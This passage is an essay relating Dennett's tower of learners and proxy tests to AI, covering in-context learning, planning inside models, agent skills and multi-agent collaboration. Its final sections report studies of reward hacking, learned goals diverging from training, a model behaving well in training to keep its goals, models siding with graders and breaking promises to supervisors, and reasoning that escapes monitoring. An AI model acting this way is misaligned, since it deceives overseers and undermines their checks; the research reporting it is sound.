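The memory changes with every token, while the outer loop slowly adjusts the weights that produce the keys and values. The rule that updates the memory is a version of Hebb's rule, and it is exactly one step of gradient descent on a simple measure of how well the memory matches keys to values. The outer loop can also have two levels, because common training methods keep a running total of recent gradients, which is a kind of memory.

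Ordinary attention is harder to describe this way, because it keeps every key and value and takes a weighted average of the values. Behrouz and colleagues point out that a weighted average is the solution to a regression problem. With values of 2 and 6 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the average is 3, which is the number that gives the smallest weighted squared error. But this is true of any average, including one worked out on a calculator. If that is enough to count as learning, the category is about as broad as Bickhard and Campbell's idea of selection, which included crystals and roadside gravel.

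The inner and outer algorithms differ in more than speed. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that the inner one can have its own learning rate, its own way of updating and biases that the outer one lacks. Information also moves only from training to context. Behrouz and colleagues compare today's models to people with amnesia who can't form new long-term memories. Their design, Hope, adds blocks that update at intermediate speeds.

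The scheme looks a lot like Campbell's hierarchy, because slow processes set up faster ones. But its levels improve by gradient descent or by solving a problem directly, rather than by blind trials.

### Thirty-five million to one

In his interview with Karpathy, Patel suggested another difference. Models seem most intelligent when they are working in context, and he wondered whether this was because they store so much more about each token there. His example was Llama 3 70B. With 16 bits for each weight, the storage available per training token is

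70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion ≈ 0.07 bits

For each token in its input, the model keeps a key and a value in every layer. It has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes:

80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes ≈ 320 kilobytes

That is about 2.6 million bits, or Patel's 35 million times as much.

But these figures measure space, which can be much larger than the information stored in it. Llama 3 chooses from about 128,000 possible tokens, so 17 bits are enough to record which one appeared. The model calculates the keys and values from the text and its weights, so they can't contain more information about the text than the text itself does. The 0.07 bits figure is also misleading because it is an average over text with a lot of repetition, and a model that reads the same fact a thousand times doesn't need a thousand times the space to store it.

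A better measure of knowledge gained is how much predictions improve. Suppose a 20-token definition raises the probability of the right word from one in a million to one in two. The gain is about 19 bits, yet the definition's keys and values take up about 52 million bits.

The extra space makes information easier to access. Karpathy compared the knowledge in a model's weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory. He said that a model asked about a book from memory often gives a roughly correct answer, but does much better if the user pastes in the chapter.

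### Trials on paper

None of this requires a model to consider an action before performing it. By the stricter definition, a Popperian creature needs a way to generate possible actions, a model that predicts their consequences, and an internal test that affects which action it performs.

Game-playing programs clearly have all of these. In AlphaZero, a neural network suggests promising moves, the rules of the game determine the resulting positions, and the network estimates the chance of winning from each. The program decides which move to explore next with a score:

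score = average result so far + c × initial probability × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

If c = 1 and there have been 100 visits so far, a move A with an average result of 0.50, an initial probability of 0.6 and 80 visits scores 0.57. A move B with an average of 0.45, a probability of 0.3 and 20 visits scores 0.59. The program explores B next, although A has the better average, because it has explored B less. The variation is far from blind, since the network's earlier training determines which moves the program focuses on.

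A later program, MuZero, learned its own model of the game instead of being told the rules. Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind found that giving it 50 seconds per move in Go instead of a tenth of a second raised its rating by more than 1,000 points, roughly the gap between a strong amateur and a top professional. The network was the same, so the improvement came from the extra internal trials.

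Language models can do something similar in writing. A model asked to make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 might write "6 × 100 + 3 × 50 = 750, which is too low" and then try (6 + 3) × 100 + 50, which works. The first attempt is a candidate, arithmetic gives its consequence, and comparison with the target is the test. Patel told Karpathy that models seemed most intelligent to him when they notice a mistake and back up like this.

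The trials happen inside the model only in a loose sense, because the model writes each step as text and then reads it back. This method is also only as good as the model's predictions, which are more accurate for arithmetic than for a customer's reaction to an email.

A model can write "wait, let me check" without then checking anything. Reward can strengthen the phrase along with everything else in a successful answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. This often changed the final answer on some tasks but made little difference on others, so on those the written reasoning didn't determine the answer.

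### A planner without a plan

Reward alone can also produce behaviour that looks like planning. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on many rounds of the two-step task. In this task, after a win that follows an unusual transition, a planner switches to the other option, while a model-free learner repeats its choice. The researchers used a model-free training method and gave the network no model of the task. The network's activity carried over from one choice to the next, and its inputs included its last action and reward.

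After training, Wang and colleagues fixed the weights. The network still adjusted to each new round through its activity alone, so it had acquired an inner loop like the one in GPT-3. More surprisingly, its choices followed the planner's pattern.

A slow model-free process had therefore built a faster one that behaved as if it were model-based, which is the kind of step Dennett's tower requires. But the network, like an animal after months of practice on this task, may just have learned a rule such as "after winning on blue, choose B". Changing the chance that each symbol leads to each screen would help distinguish planning from following such a rule. A planner that knew about the change could adjust immediately, whereas a network following the old rule would make wrong choices until it learned a new one.

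### When an agent must have a world model

An agent that can pursue many different goals can't rely on one rule like this. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that if an agent does well enough on a wide range of goals with many steps, its behaviour contains an accurate model of its environment.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent choices between goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent must press it 100 times and can aim for the door to open either at most k times or more than k times. Each goal requires a different first move, so the first move shows which goal the agent has picked. A perfect agent picks the more likely one. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 70, the door must open about 70% of the time. The observer could reconstruct the whole environment without seeing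 it by offering similar choices about every action in every state.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If it may choose a goal up to 20% less likely to succeed than the better one, the switch in this example can move by only about one count. More steps and better performance both make the reconstruction more accurate.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed rules, complete visibility and a route from every state to every other. Real life meets few of these conditions exactly. The theorem also requires an agent that can achieve a very wide range of goals, so it doesn't apply to Wang's network, which mastered a single game. The researchers also showed that an agent concerned only with the next step needn't have a model.

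An agent can also have a model in this sense without planning with it. The theorem shows that the probabilities can be extracted from the agent's choices. They could also be extracted from an enormous list of the right action for every goal, which would never generate or test anything. The theorem therefore establishes one of the three parts a Popperian creature needs, the model, and leaves open whether the agent has the other two.

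Experiments with transformers show why the breadth of goals matters. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. They could read the state of the board from its activations, and when they changed the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi directions in Manhattan. The models gave almost perfect directions, even though the street map implied by those directions was full of impossible roads. But closing 1% of the streets reduced one model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

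### Planning between the words

Researchers at Anthropic found more direct evidence of planning in 2025, when they traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, features associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted a "green" feature, the model wrote a different line leading up to that word.

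This is stronger evidence than the recordings of rats at a fork, because the researchers changed the candidate ending and the model's behaviour changed with it. The model had more than one ending available and chose its earlier words to suit one of them. It is less clear whether it predicted how each possible line would turn out and compared them, because it could have picked an ending by association and then written towards it.

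Chess provides evidence for both possibilities. In 2024 a DeepMind team trained a transformer to estimate the value of each legal move from the judgements of a strong chess program. The transformer reached grandmaster level in fast online games by playing the move with the highest value, without a search program to look ahead. In the same year, Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network inside Leela, another chess program, with its search switched off. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. Tampering with the parts that represented this future move made the network worse at choosing the present one. The network had apparently developed some of the looking ahead that people had built into the search program.

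Language models are getting better at solving hard problems without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, describes this as a problem for oversight in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), because people and programs that check a model's work often rely on its written reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

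A student who spends 40 minutes on a problem usually tries several approaches and abandons most of them. GPT-6 Astra may do the same in its activations, in which case the trials have moved inside the model. Or it may have learned from so many problems that it can go straight to a method that works, as the chess transformer went straight to a good move. The test scores fit both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find the rejected approaches inside the model and show that they affected its answer, as Anthropic did with the two possible endings of a couplet.

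## Do tools, stored notes and other agents make a model a cultural learner?

Even a model that can do long calculations in its activations may do better with a calculator. Calculators, search engines and written instructions belong to the top layer of Dennett's tower, where a creature benefits from trials that others carried out. But using a calculator adds nothing to culture. A full cultural learner also acquires new tools from others and improves some of them before passing them on. Language models clearly use tools, but it is less clear whether they can acquire and improve them or depend on people to do so, as the copiers in Rogers's model depended on the learners.

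### What a tool gives its user

*The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994) explains the distinction behind Gregory's remark about scissors. Kinetic intelligence is used to make a clever move now, while potential intelligence is the stored result of earlier work, such as the design of the scissors. Gregory called words mind-tools. Someone who knows the word "average", for example, can compare the exam results of two classes of different sizes without inventing a method.

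A better tool leaves its user less to work out, so skilful use of a good tool is weak evidence of the user's own intelligence. Dennett adds that it takes some intelligence to recognise a tool and keep it in working order. But intelligence isn't enough for a group to use a tool, because someone has to discover the technique and the others have to learn it. Some groups of chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, while others live among termites and never do.

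### Robots that copy without thinking ahead

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the psychologist Susan Blackmore have tried to build such a process with robots. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2021) describes Copybots, small two-wheeled robots that take turns performing movements and imitating what they see through a camera. Poor cameras and uneven motors cause mistakes, which other robots then copy. In one run, a triangle turned into an angular figure of eight, and accurate copying then made the figure of eight the dominant movement. In another, four robots could each remember only five movements, and 12 of the 20 movements in memory at the end were closely related. The movements also became easier for the robots to copy.

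Although the Copybots imitate, Winfield and Blackmore deny that they are Gregorian, because they have no internal model. Other robots in the series have one, and Winfield and Blackmore class these as Popperian. Every half second, these robots typically simulate 30 possible actions, each for 10 seconds into the future, which adds up to 600 seconds of simulated time per second of real time. Winfield and Blackmore reserve the Gregorian level for Storybots, a proposed design in which one robot would describe a simulated action aloud, such as turning left and hitting a wall, and a listening robot would run the story through its own simulator.

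This follows Dennett's definition, since his Gregorian creatures are Popperian creatures with something added. But it gives odd results as a test of cultural learning. The basic Storybots would clear their memory after every decision, so the listener would retain nothing from a story, whereas the Copybots already store movements and pass them on. One kind of Copybot combined copying with learning by reward and learned faster than robots that had only reward, so it benefited from other robots' trials without previewing anything.

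An internal model helps a cultural learner reject bad advice before acting on it, but it isn't what makes the learning cultural. The basic Copybots fall short for a different reason. Their movements don't help them do anything, and they choose at random which ones to perform, so the only thing that improves is how easy the movements are to copy.

### What an error message does

Van Duijn and colleagues use "agent" to mean a model plus a harness, the software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. If the model requests 48,317 × 7,926 from a calculator, the harness returns 382,960,542. Web searches work the same way, except that the result may be wrong. With a code interpreter, which runs whatever program it receives, a model can make a new tool for its current task.

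Suppose the model writes a program to average the "price" column of a spreadsheet. The interpreter returns an error because no column has that name. The model requests a list of the columns, finds "unit_price" and corrects the program. This is trial and error with an outside test, because the error appears however confident the model was. Written reasoning alone has no such test. The error message also gives some idea of what went wrong, so the model gets some guidance for its next attempt as well as evidence that the last one failed.

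The test catches only some mistakes. A program that averages the wrong column still runs without an error. Some trials also do harm, because a command can delete the wrong file before the model sees the result. And unless something stores the correction, the model may look for "price" again in the next session.

### Skills on file

Winfield's *Walterian Creatures* (2007) proposed adding a floor to Dennett's tower for machines that could download any skill that one of them had learned. Agents now do something similar with files, also called skills, that contain instructions and sometimes code. The harness adds a skill to the model's input when a task needs it. The model's weights stay the same, so different models can use the same file.

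*SkillsBench* (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness, and all of them did better with skills curated by people. On three of the combinations, the agents also wrote their own skills before attempting the tasks. The curated skills raised the share of tasks solved by 18 to 25 percentage points, while the self-written ones lowered it by 8 to 12 points compared with having no skills.

They do better when something tests the skills first. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically. On the SkillsBench tasks, it compared several sources of skills:

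| Skills available to the agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent | 42.9% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |
| Improved automatically by Skill∞ | 60.7% |

The curated skills were still better in some subject areas. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports a more direct comparison, in which one system's success rate fell from 71.1% to 41.1% when researchers removed the component that checked new skills. An unchecked skill can do lasting harm because the agent repeats the same mistake every time it reads the file.

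Stored skills can also replace some reasoning. *Learning by Doing* (2026) built skills from records of runs that had passed a check and gave the skills to three small models. On the EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks, all three models did better with skills at the lowest reasoning effort than without skills at the highest. GPT-6 Luna, for instance, solved 37.9% of the tasks instead of 33.3%. On another set of tasks, extra reasoning helped two of the three models more than skills did.

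### Eight lives and a 300-character note

If an agent learns only part of what it needs before it stops, its successor has to build on unfinished work. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much is lost in the handover, using 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. At the start, the agent doesn't know that two of the lamps show how to set the dials, that one button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, or that everything stops if the agent takes too long. The layout and starting values change with every life, so memorising a sequence of moves doesn't help.

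In one arrangement, a single agent played eight lives and remembered all of them. In another, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. Liu had a 300-character statement of the rules for every world, and agents that read it nearly always succeeded, so the notes had enough space. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.96 in a single life without help. Over the last four of the eight lives, it averaged 3.77 in the chain and 4.41 with full memory.

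The chain therefore did accumulate knowledge, but slowly. For four of the six models Liu tested, the eighth agent did about as well as the lone agent in its fourth life, and for the other two it did slightly worse than that. To find out why, Liu ran further versions on the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most:

| What the next agent received | Average score in lives 5–8 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
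| A note based on the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory, because the agent never changed | 4.24 |

Changing the agent made no real difference, but limiting the record to 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 points. Writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82. Asking the writers to revise the old note, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, hardly helped.

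Liu's explanation is that agents write down their conclusions, and when a rule takes several lives to discover, no single agent has enough evidence to conclude that it is true. Suppose that two rules seem equally likely at first, and that the evidence from each life favours the true one by 3 to 2. The evidence from eight lives favours it by 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1, which makes it 96% likely. But the evidence from one life makes it only 60% likely, so agents that write down only what they are 90% sure of will never mention it, and each successor starts from nothing. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) describes the ideal alternative, in which every learner passes on its exact degrees of belief. Such a chain does as well as one learner who has seen all the evidence.

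Dennett remarked that human culture contains information that no single person has ever understood. A full record can carry such information, which is hard to fit into short notes. The worlds were small and artificial, so the loss may be much larger or smaller in real work.

### Learning a code, building a protocol

Agents can also pick up a tool by watching others use it. In an experiment in *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), one agent saw the symptoms of an imaginary alien patient and another had the list of treatments. Every character they sent used up a second. When time was short and they could confer between rounds, strong models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 developed terse codes that people couldn't understand.

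The researchers then replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen the messages and actions but not the discussions in which the others had agreed on the code. Newcomers still learned the code, sometimes by asking what a term meant. Weaker models that had failed to invent a code could also learn an existing one. This is good evidence that models can acquire a mind-tool from other models, but weaker evidence of accumulation, because a newcomer can learn a code without improving it.

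*TerraLingua* (2026) looked for accumulation in a simulated world where agents had to find food, lived for at most 100 time steps and could leave texts for later agents. Some texts built on earlier ones. In one case, notes about first meetings led to proposals for working together, then to a protocol for sharing energy and a detailed master plan. (Another language model decided which texts had influenced which.)

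More elaborate texts didn't obviously help the agents survive. Populations lasted 1,671 steps on average in the standard version, and 2,251 when agents could write texts but not read them. Each version was run only five times, so chance may explain part of the difference. The study also suggests that agents with less to read had an easier time. In a version where agents were urged to be creative, each wrote nearly twice as many texts, and their populations died out after about 108 steps. As in Rogers's model, behaviour that spreads among individuals doesn't necessarily make the population better off.

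### Thirteen agents and a shared record

Improvement is easier to measure when a research problem has a numerical score. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had 13 coding agents work for nearly 12 days on setting the weights of a new language model without training it, using only the weights and outputs of 141 existing models. Nobody assigned the agents tasks. They published every experiment, idea and failure in a shared record and could build on anything there.

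The agents reduced the new model's prediction error from 3.39 to 1.90 bits per byte of text. A similar model trained in the normal way gets about 1.0. No single agent put together the best method, which came at the end of a line of 145 contributions from 15 accounts, including those of all 13 agents.

But the first 18 of the 1,124 scored attempts achieved about 98% of the total reduction. Agents could see which method was leading and mostly made small changes to it. After five days, the researchers added a display of neglected ideas and told eight of the agents to consult it. Within hours, one agent got a useful result from a part of the network that the others had been ignoring, and another used that result to set a new best score.

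Zhang and colleagues didn't run the same agents without a shared record, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the sharing helped. But it shows that agents can improve one another's work over many steps, and that a visible leader can narrow their search.

### Mutations from a library

Some systems organise this kind of work as an evolutionary search. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a population of programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that a language model proposes changes to these programs, a scoring function tests the results, and the best become parents of the next generation. The language model's weights never change. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, runs a similar search over coding agents that rewrite their own code. It favours parents that perform well but have had few offspring,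 so it can choose an agent even when another scores higher.

These systems have inheritance, variation and selection, but the variation is far from blind. AlphaEvolve, for example, worked on the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. This number is 12 in ordinary space but unknown in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous record.

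In 2026, agents on EinsteinArena, a public platform where they post solutions and discuss open problems, found room for one more ball. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent had posted an arrangement of 594 balls with tiny overlaps. Another agent started from that arrangement and replaced the scoring formula with a smoother one that a standard method could minimise, which cut the remaining error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It then found that most of the numbers describing the balls' relative positions were almost whole, and rounding them gave an exact solution. The researchers later had agents extend the method to 604 balls.

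The agent worked on the arrangement using mathematical techniques that people had developed over centuries and that it had presumably learned from their writing. Blind mutation would have nudged the arrangement's 6,534 coordinates (11 for each of 594 balls) at random. The agent's approach reverses the order of Dennett's tower, in which natural selection comes first and culture last, because a system made from culture supplies informed mutations and a selection process then filters them. Heintz's objection to Campbell applies fully here, because the knowledge that makes a change likely to succeed also produces the change.

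Informed mutations make very short searches possible. *The Little Scientist* (2026) mentions a later system, ShinkaEvolve, that matched or beat the best known results on several tasks after trying as few as 150 programs. If the edits had been random, most of those 150 programs would probably have failed to run.

If the mutations are this good, the evolutionary machinery may not matter much. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a system that broke ten records for fitting circles into a shape, at a total cost of $28. The system kept only its current best program instead of a population, and called a language model once per round. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) also found that simpler methods are competitive, and *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that a simpler way of sampling programs gave better results than evolution.

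Developers seldom check this. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-improving systems for recommending and ranking items, none of which was compared with random search on the same budget. The gains in this field are real, but they may come more from the language model than from the population around it. All these methods still need a test to tell a better program from a worse one, so they are still forms of generate and test, though much more of the knowledge goes into generating the candidates.

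### A culture of their own?

In October 2025 Patel presented Karpathy with an argument by the AI researcher Quintin Pope. Pope argued that people needed tens of thousands of years to build a culture that could accumulate knowledge, but models get the benefit at once because they can train on the same text and on one another's output. Karpathy only partly agreed, saying that models had no culture of their own because they didn't write things down for each other or build up knowledge for their own purposes. He imagined a giant scratchpad that a model would edit as it worked, or a book that one model wrote for others to read. He thought the models of the time were too childlike to create anything like this.

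Agora's record, which began the following April, closely resembles Karpathy's scratchpad. EinsteinArena's discussion boards have a similar role, and skill files are short manuals that one model can write for another. Karpathy's description was fair when he gave it but is now out of date, because models can acquire knowledge from other models, improve it and pass it on, at least within a project that has a clear score.

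These projects still rely heavily on people, who chose the problems, wrote the tests and, in Agora's case, stepped in when the search narrowed. EinsteinArena's researchers also had to rewrite the test for the kissing number to use 80-digit arithmetic, because ordinary computer arithmetic wasn't precise enough to distinguish a valid arrangement from one in which the balls overlapped very slightly.

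## What happens when an inner test departs from the outer one it stands in for?

Like the original kissing-number test, the tests in every layer above natural selection are quick and convenient but only approximate what matters.

Campbell's vicarious selectors are tests of this kind. An animal could find out whether a berry is safe by eating it and seeing whether it survives, but tasting it first is quicker and much less risky. Principia Cybernetica Web describes an organism's retained knowledge as a filter that new trials must pass before they meet the environment, and in the case of taste, natural selection made that filter.

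Suppose a bird finds 1,000 berries, 100 of them poisonous. It rejects the bitter ones, which include 90 of the poisonous berries and 180 of the safe ones. This is a worthwhile trade-off if the poison is dangerous. But if a new plant arrives whose poison isn't bitter, rejecting bitter berries won't protect the bird from it.

### Sweetness without sugar

For most of the history of fruit-eating animals, a sweet taste has been a good sign of energy. Saccharin, which chemists discovered in 1879, is about 300 times as sweet as the same weight of sugar but provides no energy. In 1950 the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed that hungry rats still learned to make the choices that led to saccharin.

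A simple rule for learning from reward shows what goes wrong:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (sweetness − old value)

If saccharin has a sweetness of 1, ten drinks raise its value from 0 to 0.89. Energy doesn't appear in the rule. The rat is learning as it should, but from the wrong reward, so a faster learner would acquire the useless habit sooner.

A test that is reliable on average can also fail badly when an animal searches hard for whatever scores highest on it. Suppose 95 of 100 sweet foods are fruits and the other five contain saccharin, which makes them the sweetest. An animal that picks one at random gets energy 95% of the time, but one that tastes them all and eats the sweetest gets no energy.

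Real animals have some protection against this. In 2020 Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues let mice choose between sugar water and artificially sweetened water. The mice drank similar amounts of both at first, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar water. Cells in the gut detect sugar and signal the brain, and this slower inner test corrects the one made by taste. It can't help a dog that drinks antifreeze, which is sweet and can kill before the dog learns to avoid it.

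Natural selection can change which tastes an animal detects. Cats, which live on meat, have lost a working receptor for sweetness. But such a change takes many generations, and people have had saccharin for only five or six.

### A chain of substitutes

In Dennett's tower, each test stands in for an earlier one. Reproduction comes first, and the others follow from it:

| Test | What it stands in for | How the two can separate |
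|---|---|---|
| Felt reward | Survival and reproduction | Drugs produce pleasure without any benefit, and contraception separates sex from offspring |
| Predicted reward | Felt reward | The animal's model is wrong about what an action will do |
| Social approval | Other people's experience of what works | People approve for other reasons, or misjudge what worked |

Errors can build up along the chain of tests. If each test gives the same result as the one before it 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, social approval agrees with reproduction only about 76% of the time.

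A planner that picks the option with the highest estimate has the same problem as the animal that takes the sweetest food. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good routes, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the route that looks best will look about 2.5 points better than it is. Comparing more routes makes this overestimate larger.

Social approval fails most easily as a test where people can't see what caused a result. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* contrasts farming with traditional medicine. Farming practices tend to improve because farmers get regular feedback on their crops and the causes are fairly simple. But in medicine, many patients recover whatever the healer does. If 80% would recover untreated and a harmful remedy lowers this to 75%, the remedy still appears to work three times out of four.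 Detecting the harm reliably would take roughly 1,100 patients who received the remedy and as many who didn't.

### A slow test behind the fast ones

Gwern, an essayist who writes about statistics and AI, thinks that fast inner tests need a slow outer one as a backstop. The outer test, such as death or bankruptcy, depends directly on what happened. Learning from it alone is very inefficient, because a company makes millions of decisions and bankruptcy doesn't show which ones were bad. So the company has to use quicker measures, such as its number of daily users. Those measures can be badly wrong for years, but a company that never makes money eventually fails.

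His clearest example is the agents that Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained in 2018 to play capture the flag. Learning from wins and losses alone would have been extremely slow, so each agent also had its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag. An agent could collect plenty of these rewards and still lose, for instance by ignoring its teammates. An outer process therefore compared the 30 agents by whether they won, and replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. The internal rewards were among the things altered, so selection for winning gradually shaped them too.

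This backstop works because losing a match does no lasting damage. The researchers could run as many matches as they liked, and when one agent's rewards led it astray, there were others to copy. Without those conditions the argument is much weaker. Bickhard and Campbell use the term "absorbing condition" for a state that a process can enter but not leave. If a society has a 1% chance each year of a collapse from which it can't recover, it has a 63% chance of collapsing within a century. People can use that collapse to choose better rules only if other societies survive it.

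The failures also have to be fairly independent. If each of 30 agents independently has a 10% chance of acquiring disastrous rewards, it is almost impossible for all of them to do so. If the risk comes from a design flaw they all share, the chance that they all fail together is 10%. Copies of a language model have identical weights, so a fault in one is normally a fault in all of them.

Even when failures are survivable and frequent, they may only remove the worst cases. Gwern points out that companies vary and go bankrupt but can't copy themselves accurately, so a successful company doesn't fill the economy with others like it. Bankruptcy sets a minimum standard but doesn't produce the steady improvement that selection does in bacteria.

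Gwern also sees pain as a backstop within a single life, because it keeps plans tied to the state of the body. He recounts how the doctor Paul Brand tried to make gloves and socks that would warn patients who couldn't feel pain. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the devices gave electric shocks instead, patients switched them off to do the dangerous thing and then switched them on again, so a backstop evidently has to be hard for the learner to disable.

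Pain is a stand-in for injury, and chronic pain can continue after the injury has healed. Whether a test counts as inner or outer depends on which layer it is compared with, so pain is an outer test relative to planning but an inner one relative to natural selection.

### Two gaps in AI training

Reinforcement fine-tuning has two places where a test can depart from what it stands in for. First, the grader's scores may not match what the developers want. In reward hacking, a model exploits this gap by earning a high score without doing the task, for example by altering the tests its program is supposed to pass.

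The second gap is between the score and whatever the trained model comes to pursue. Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew attention to it in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They were concerned with networks, which didn't yet exist, that would search for good actions according to a criterion of their own. Training checks only behaviour, so any criterion that leads to the same behaviour during training earns the same score. They cited human beings as a precedent, since natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who often want other things. They also described a worse possibility, in which a system that understood its situation might behave well during training to keep its own goals, then stop once training could no longer change it.

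A simple version of the second gap appeared in a video game. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which in training had always earned the same reward as going for the coin. An agent can do this without searching or planning, so a learned criterion can depart from the intended one even in a system much simpler than those Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

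### Models that side with the grader

A language model may learn a more general rule than "go right", which is to work out what its grader will reward and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

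The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. These described a world in which the grader prefers one way of writing a piece of code and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote code, and the measure was

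gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when the grader prefers B

A model that sides with the grader has a positive gap, and one that sides with users has a negative gap.

The documents have to put the two in conflict. In an early experiment without this conflict, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style. It adopted the style because it decided that the leadership must want to comply with the law. Similarly, a model could follow the grader's taste because it assumes that users share it. In short programming tasks with opposed preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

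Højmark and colleagues then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their choices changed little in comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as users against European law.

A further test gave the model a choice between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task:

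| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed honesty would earn reward. Its good behaviour depended heavily on that belief, so its behaviour under a different grader would be hard to predict from a good result on an honesty test.

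Learning to cheat strengthens the tendency. Højmark and colleagues also measured versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to reward-hack. Their average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Højmark and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally represents tasks differently according to how easy they are to cheat on. Suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is better evidence than a model's written remarks about graders, because it shows that the representation affects what the model does.

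Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to make reward-seeking inevitable. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on automatically checked answers, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 probably had far less of this training than o3, which might explain the difference, but a single commercial training run is limited evidence for a general rule.

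### Why a trait spreads

Biologists have an equation for how selection changes the average of a trait, named after the American George Price. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement fine-tuning. In the simplified training step that is equivalent to natural selection, where every answer has its own probability, it becomes approximately

change in the trait's average = step size × covariance of advantage and trait

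The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to score above average. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, with an advantage of +1, and half are wrong, with an advantage of −1. The phrase "let me double-check" appears in 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The covariance is then 0.1, and with a step size of 0.1 the phrase goes from 50% of answers to 51% in one step. This happens even if the phrase doesn't help the model get the answer right.

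*Trait Hitchhiking* demonstrates the effect in a small artificial system. The reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action, but the researchers gave some actions a label correlated with quality. The label became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the rewards were the same in every version. Similarly, in Fodor's argument, the noise of the heart spread because it came with pumping blood.

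In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) adopts the idea that patterns of computation inside a model gain or lose influence over its actions through selection. A reward-seeking pattern could have an advantage over more specialised ones because it is useful in many tasks.

An example with invented numbers shows how large that advantage can be. Suppose a model has a special trick for each type of task, and reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times weaker than any of them. In each of 100 training rounds, the relevant trick and reward-seeking both succeed and grow by 10%. If all the rounds use one type of task, reward-seeking is still 1,000 times weaker at the end. With ten types of task and ten rounds of each, every trick grows only 2.6-fold, while reward-seeking grows nearly 14,000-fold and ends up about five times as strong as any trick.

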